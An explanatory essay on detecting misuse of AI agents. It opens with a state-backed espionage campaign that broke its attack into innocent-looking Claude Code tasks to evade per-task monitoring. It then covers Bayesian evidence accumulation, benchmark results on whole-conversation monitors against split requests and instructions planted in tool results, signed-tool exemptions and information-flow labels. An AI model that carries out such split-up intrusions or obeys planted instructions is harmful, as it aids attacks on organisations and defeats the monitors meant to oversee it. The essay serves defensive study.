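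### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

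The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. Their software divided the operation into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software also tracked the whole attack and combined results from many sessions. A monitor that judged single tasks could have judged each one correctly and still missed the attack. Even a complete record of one session would have shown only part of it.

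The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but Anthropic doesn't say exactly which signal led to it or how long the group had been active. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Speed alone is weak evidence because legitimate automated agents are also fast, but it is stronger evidence when combined with days of probing other people's systems.

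Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans couldn't undo the intrusions that had already succeeded. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing better ways to investigate large operations spread over many parts. It also began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

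A harmless-looking task can also hide a larger purpose within a single agent system. When a Claude Code agent delegates work to a subagent, the agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so any task looks authorized to a monitor that reads only the subagent's log. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and reviews everything the subagent did before the main agent receives the results. This works because the agent that divides the work is inside the monitored system, whereas in the espionage campaign the attackers' own software divided the work.

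### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose one session in 1,000 is misuse, so the prior odds of misuse are 1 to 999. Suppose also that a certain kind of step, such as listing the programs on a server, is twice as likely in a misuse session as in an honest one. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by 2 each time such a step occurs:

odds after n steps = (1/999) × 2ⁿ.

| Steps observed | Odds of misuse | Probability |
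|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 128 to 999 | 11.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |

A monitor that raises an alarm at 10% and judges each step alone starts from odds of 1 to 999 every time, so it reaches 0.2% at each of ten steps and never raises an alarm. A monitor that carries the odds forward doubles them at each step and raises an alarm at the seventh.

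Steps that look ordinary are evidence against misuse. Suppose suspicious steps make up 40% of steps in misuse sessions and 20% in honest ones. A suspicious step is then twice as likely in a misuse session as in an honest one, and any other step is 0.75 times as likely (60% versus 80%). After five steps of each kind, the combined likelihood ratio is 2⁵ × 0.75⁵ ≈ 7.6, which gives a probability of misuse of about 0.8%. A monitor that counted only the suspicious steps would report 3.1%.

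The formula also assumes that the steps within each type of session are independent, so one step doesn't change how likely the next is. But real work follows routines, and an administrator who lists the programs on a server will probably go on to check their versions, their settings and who can use them.

In the extreme case, anyone who takes the first step always takes the other nine, honest or not. The later steps then add no evidence, and the probability of misuse stays at 0.2%, but a monitor that multiplies the odds once for each of the ten steps reports 51%. If this routine occurs in 2% of misuse sessions and 1% of honest ones, a million sessions include 20 cases of misuse and 9,990 honest sessions that contain it. The monitor rates all 10,010 as more likely misuse than not, and the staff who review them find about one real case in every 500.

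The correct calculation multiplies, for each step eᵢ, the ratio

P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, misuse) / P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, honest use).

In the extreme case, the ratio is 2 for the first step and 1 for every other step. To estimate these ratios for real work, a company needs many complete records of misuse, and misuse is rare.

Genuine security testers are an especially hard case because they take many of the same steps as attackers. What sets them apart is the target owner's consent, which the log may not show. This is a good reason to check who the users are as well as what they type. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety documentation for a model released in March 2026, lists trust-based access and actor-level enforcement alongside a conversation monitor.

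### Monitors that read the whole conversation

Pramod and colleagues tested how much it helps a monitor to read more than one message. They assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some, a user had split a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction came from a tool result, such as an email. The table shows results with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and false alarms limited to 10%.

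| What the monitor judged | Split requests caught | First alarm at the right time | Planted instructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, by its apparent intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | Could not meet the limit |
| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Passages that another step had extracted | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

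Another measure is the AUC, the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. For split requests, it was 0.90 for the monitor that saw one message and 0.96 for the one that judged the whole conversation's intent. Judging single messages is quite useful here because many of these attacks contain at least one message that looks bad by itself. But the monitor that was best at catching split requests had an AUC of only 0.52 on planted instructions, little better than guessing. The most reliable design read everything and then judged what the agent was doing.

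Alarms were poorly timed throughout. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that is still harmless, and one at message 71 would come too late. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps. The timing figures are slightly too favorable because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring.

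Gemma 4 also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so real conversations could give different results. Language models labelled where the harm began in the split requests. When two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time.

As with scanners for sets of skills, the biggest practical obstacle is that misuse is rare. If it occurs in 1,000 of a million sessions, the monitor in the second row catches 956 cases, compared with 784 for the one that reads single messages. At the benchmark's 10% limit on false alarms, either could also raise up to 99,900 of them, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, a hundredth of the benchmark's limit. A monitor usually catches fewer attacks when the limit is tighter.

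Auto mode limits the disruption from false alarms by sending a blocked action back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. It brings in a person only after repeated blocks, which is also a crude way of adding up evidence over a session.

Reading whole conversations also takes more computation. In a conversation of 70 messages, a monitor that rereads everything at each new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 70 = 2,485 messages, while one that reads only the latest message reads 70. Storing intermediate results between readings can avoid much of the repetition. Extracting suspicious passages before scoring them, as in the last row, takes two model calls for every message from the agent.

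### Exemptions for signed tools

None of this helps with steps that the monitor skips. Antivirus software had the same problem before AI agents did. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras's *Certified Malware* (2017) reported that antivirus programs often don't scan files that carry a digital signature. The study found 325 signed malware samples, 189 of them with valid signatures, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*. The other 136 had malformed signatures, which any correct check would have rejected. Yet Schneier's *Signed Malware* points out that most antivirus programs missed known malware that carried an invalid signature.

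The main remedy for an abused signature is to revoke the certificate behind it. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Broken Shield* that it is hard to judge how well revocation works, because the certificate system is spread over many organisations and largely closed to outsiders.

Since then, criminals have turned signing into a service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that obtained short-lived certificates through Microsoft's own signing platform and used them to sign malware for other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 certificates and disrupted the service in May 2026. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the signatures made the malware more likely to run and pass security checks, and that the group had repeatedly adapted to earlier countermeasures.

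A monitor can use a signature as evidence without exempting the tool. Suppose 90% of harmless tools and 30% of malicious ones are signed. A signature then divides the odds of misuse by three. The monitor should apply this division only once, because all ten steps in the earlier example share the same signature. With a signed tool, those ten independent steps give odds of about 341 to 999, a probability of 25%, which is above an alarm threshold of 10%. If the monitor exempts the tool, it never counts the ten steps, and the probability stays near zero.

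A signature also becomes weaker evidence that a tool is legitimate as criminals find signatures easier to buy. If 90% of malicious tools are signed, the same share as legitimate ones, the ratio is 1 and a signature is no evidence either way. Even a legitimate, correctly signed email program will send out a stolen file if an agent attaches it.

### Following the data

Information-flow control, a general form of the data permissions suggested for agent skills, deals with that last problem by checking the data as well as the tool. The system gives each piece of data a label, such as 0 for public and 1 for private. Anything made from data a and b gets the stricter label,

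L(result) = max(L(a), L(b)),

and only data labelled 0 may leave the system, whoever signed the tool that handles it. A second set of labels, for trustworthiness, can stop text from an unknown web page from determining which command an agent runs.

Language models make this difficult because anything in a model's context may influence what it writes. After an agent has read one patient record, a strict system has to treat all its later output as private, even if it is unrelated to the record, such as a lunch order. One solution is to give the model a placeholder, such as "record 1", so it can plan how to use the record without reading it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that placeholders keep the guarantee exact but can slow agents considerably. It also calls for principled rules on when a system may safely relax a label.

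*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, describes two systems of this kind. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from outside data and restricts how that data can influence the agent's actions. Fides attaches labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces them while the agent runs.

Other tools try to detect flows that exact rules miss. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tracks information even when a model rewords it, bases a decision on it, or stores it in memory for a later session. On 400 test scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint detected forbidden flows substantially better than Fides. *SafeFlow* (2026) reconstructs the path of data through several cooperating agents. Language models do part of the reconstruction, and their results may vary between runs. Fixed rules then judge the path, but they can't restore a connection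 that a model missed.

Labels protect whoever sets them. A hospital could use them to stop a planted instruction, or a pair of skills, from leaking its records. They would not have stopped the espionage group, which wanted the stolen data to reach its own computers and would have set its labels to allow that. To find malicious customers, an AI company still has to look for patterns across sessions and accounts.

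Linking people's actions across days or weeks means keeping records of them, and most of those actions are honest work. Pramod and colleagues call monitoring a form of surveillance and are especially concerned about false alarms. They tested conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful, and most of the models they used as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Reviewers might therefore read a user's conversation even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

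Anthropic's 2026 comparison of auto mode with manual approval used real sessions only from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. This protects privacy, but the results may not hold for other users. In the espionage case, Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so its log omitted any steps the group took with another company's model. Companies could fill that gap by pooling their logs, but this would expose many more innocent customers. Sharing only what they learn about confirmed attackers would expose far fewer people, but they could do so only after somebody had detected the attack.
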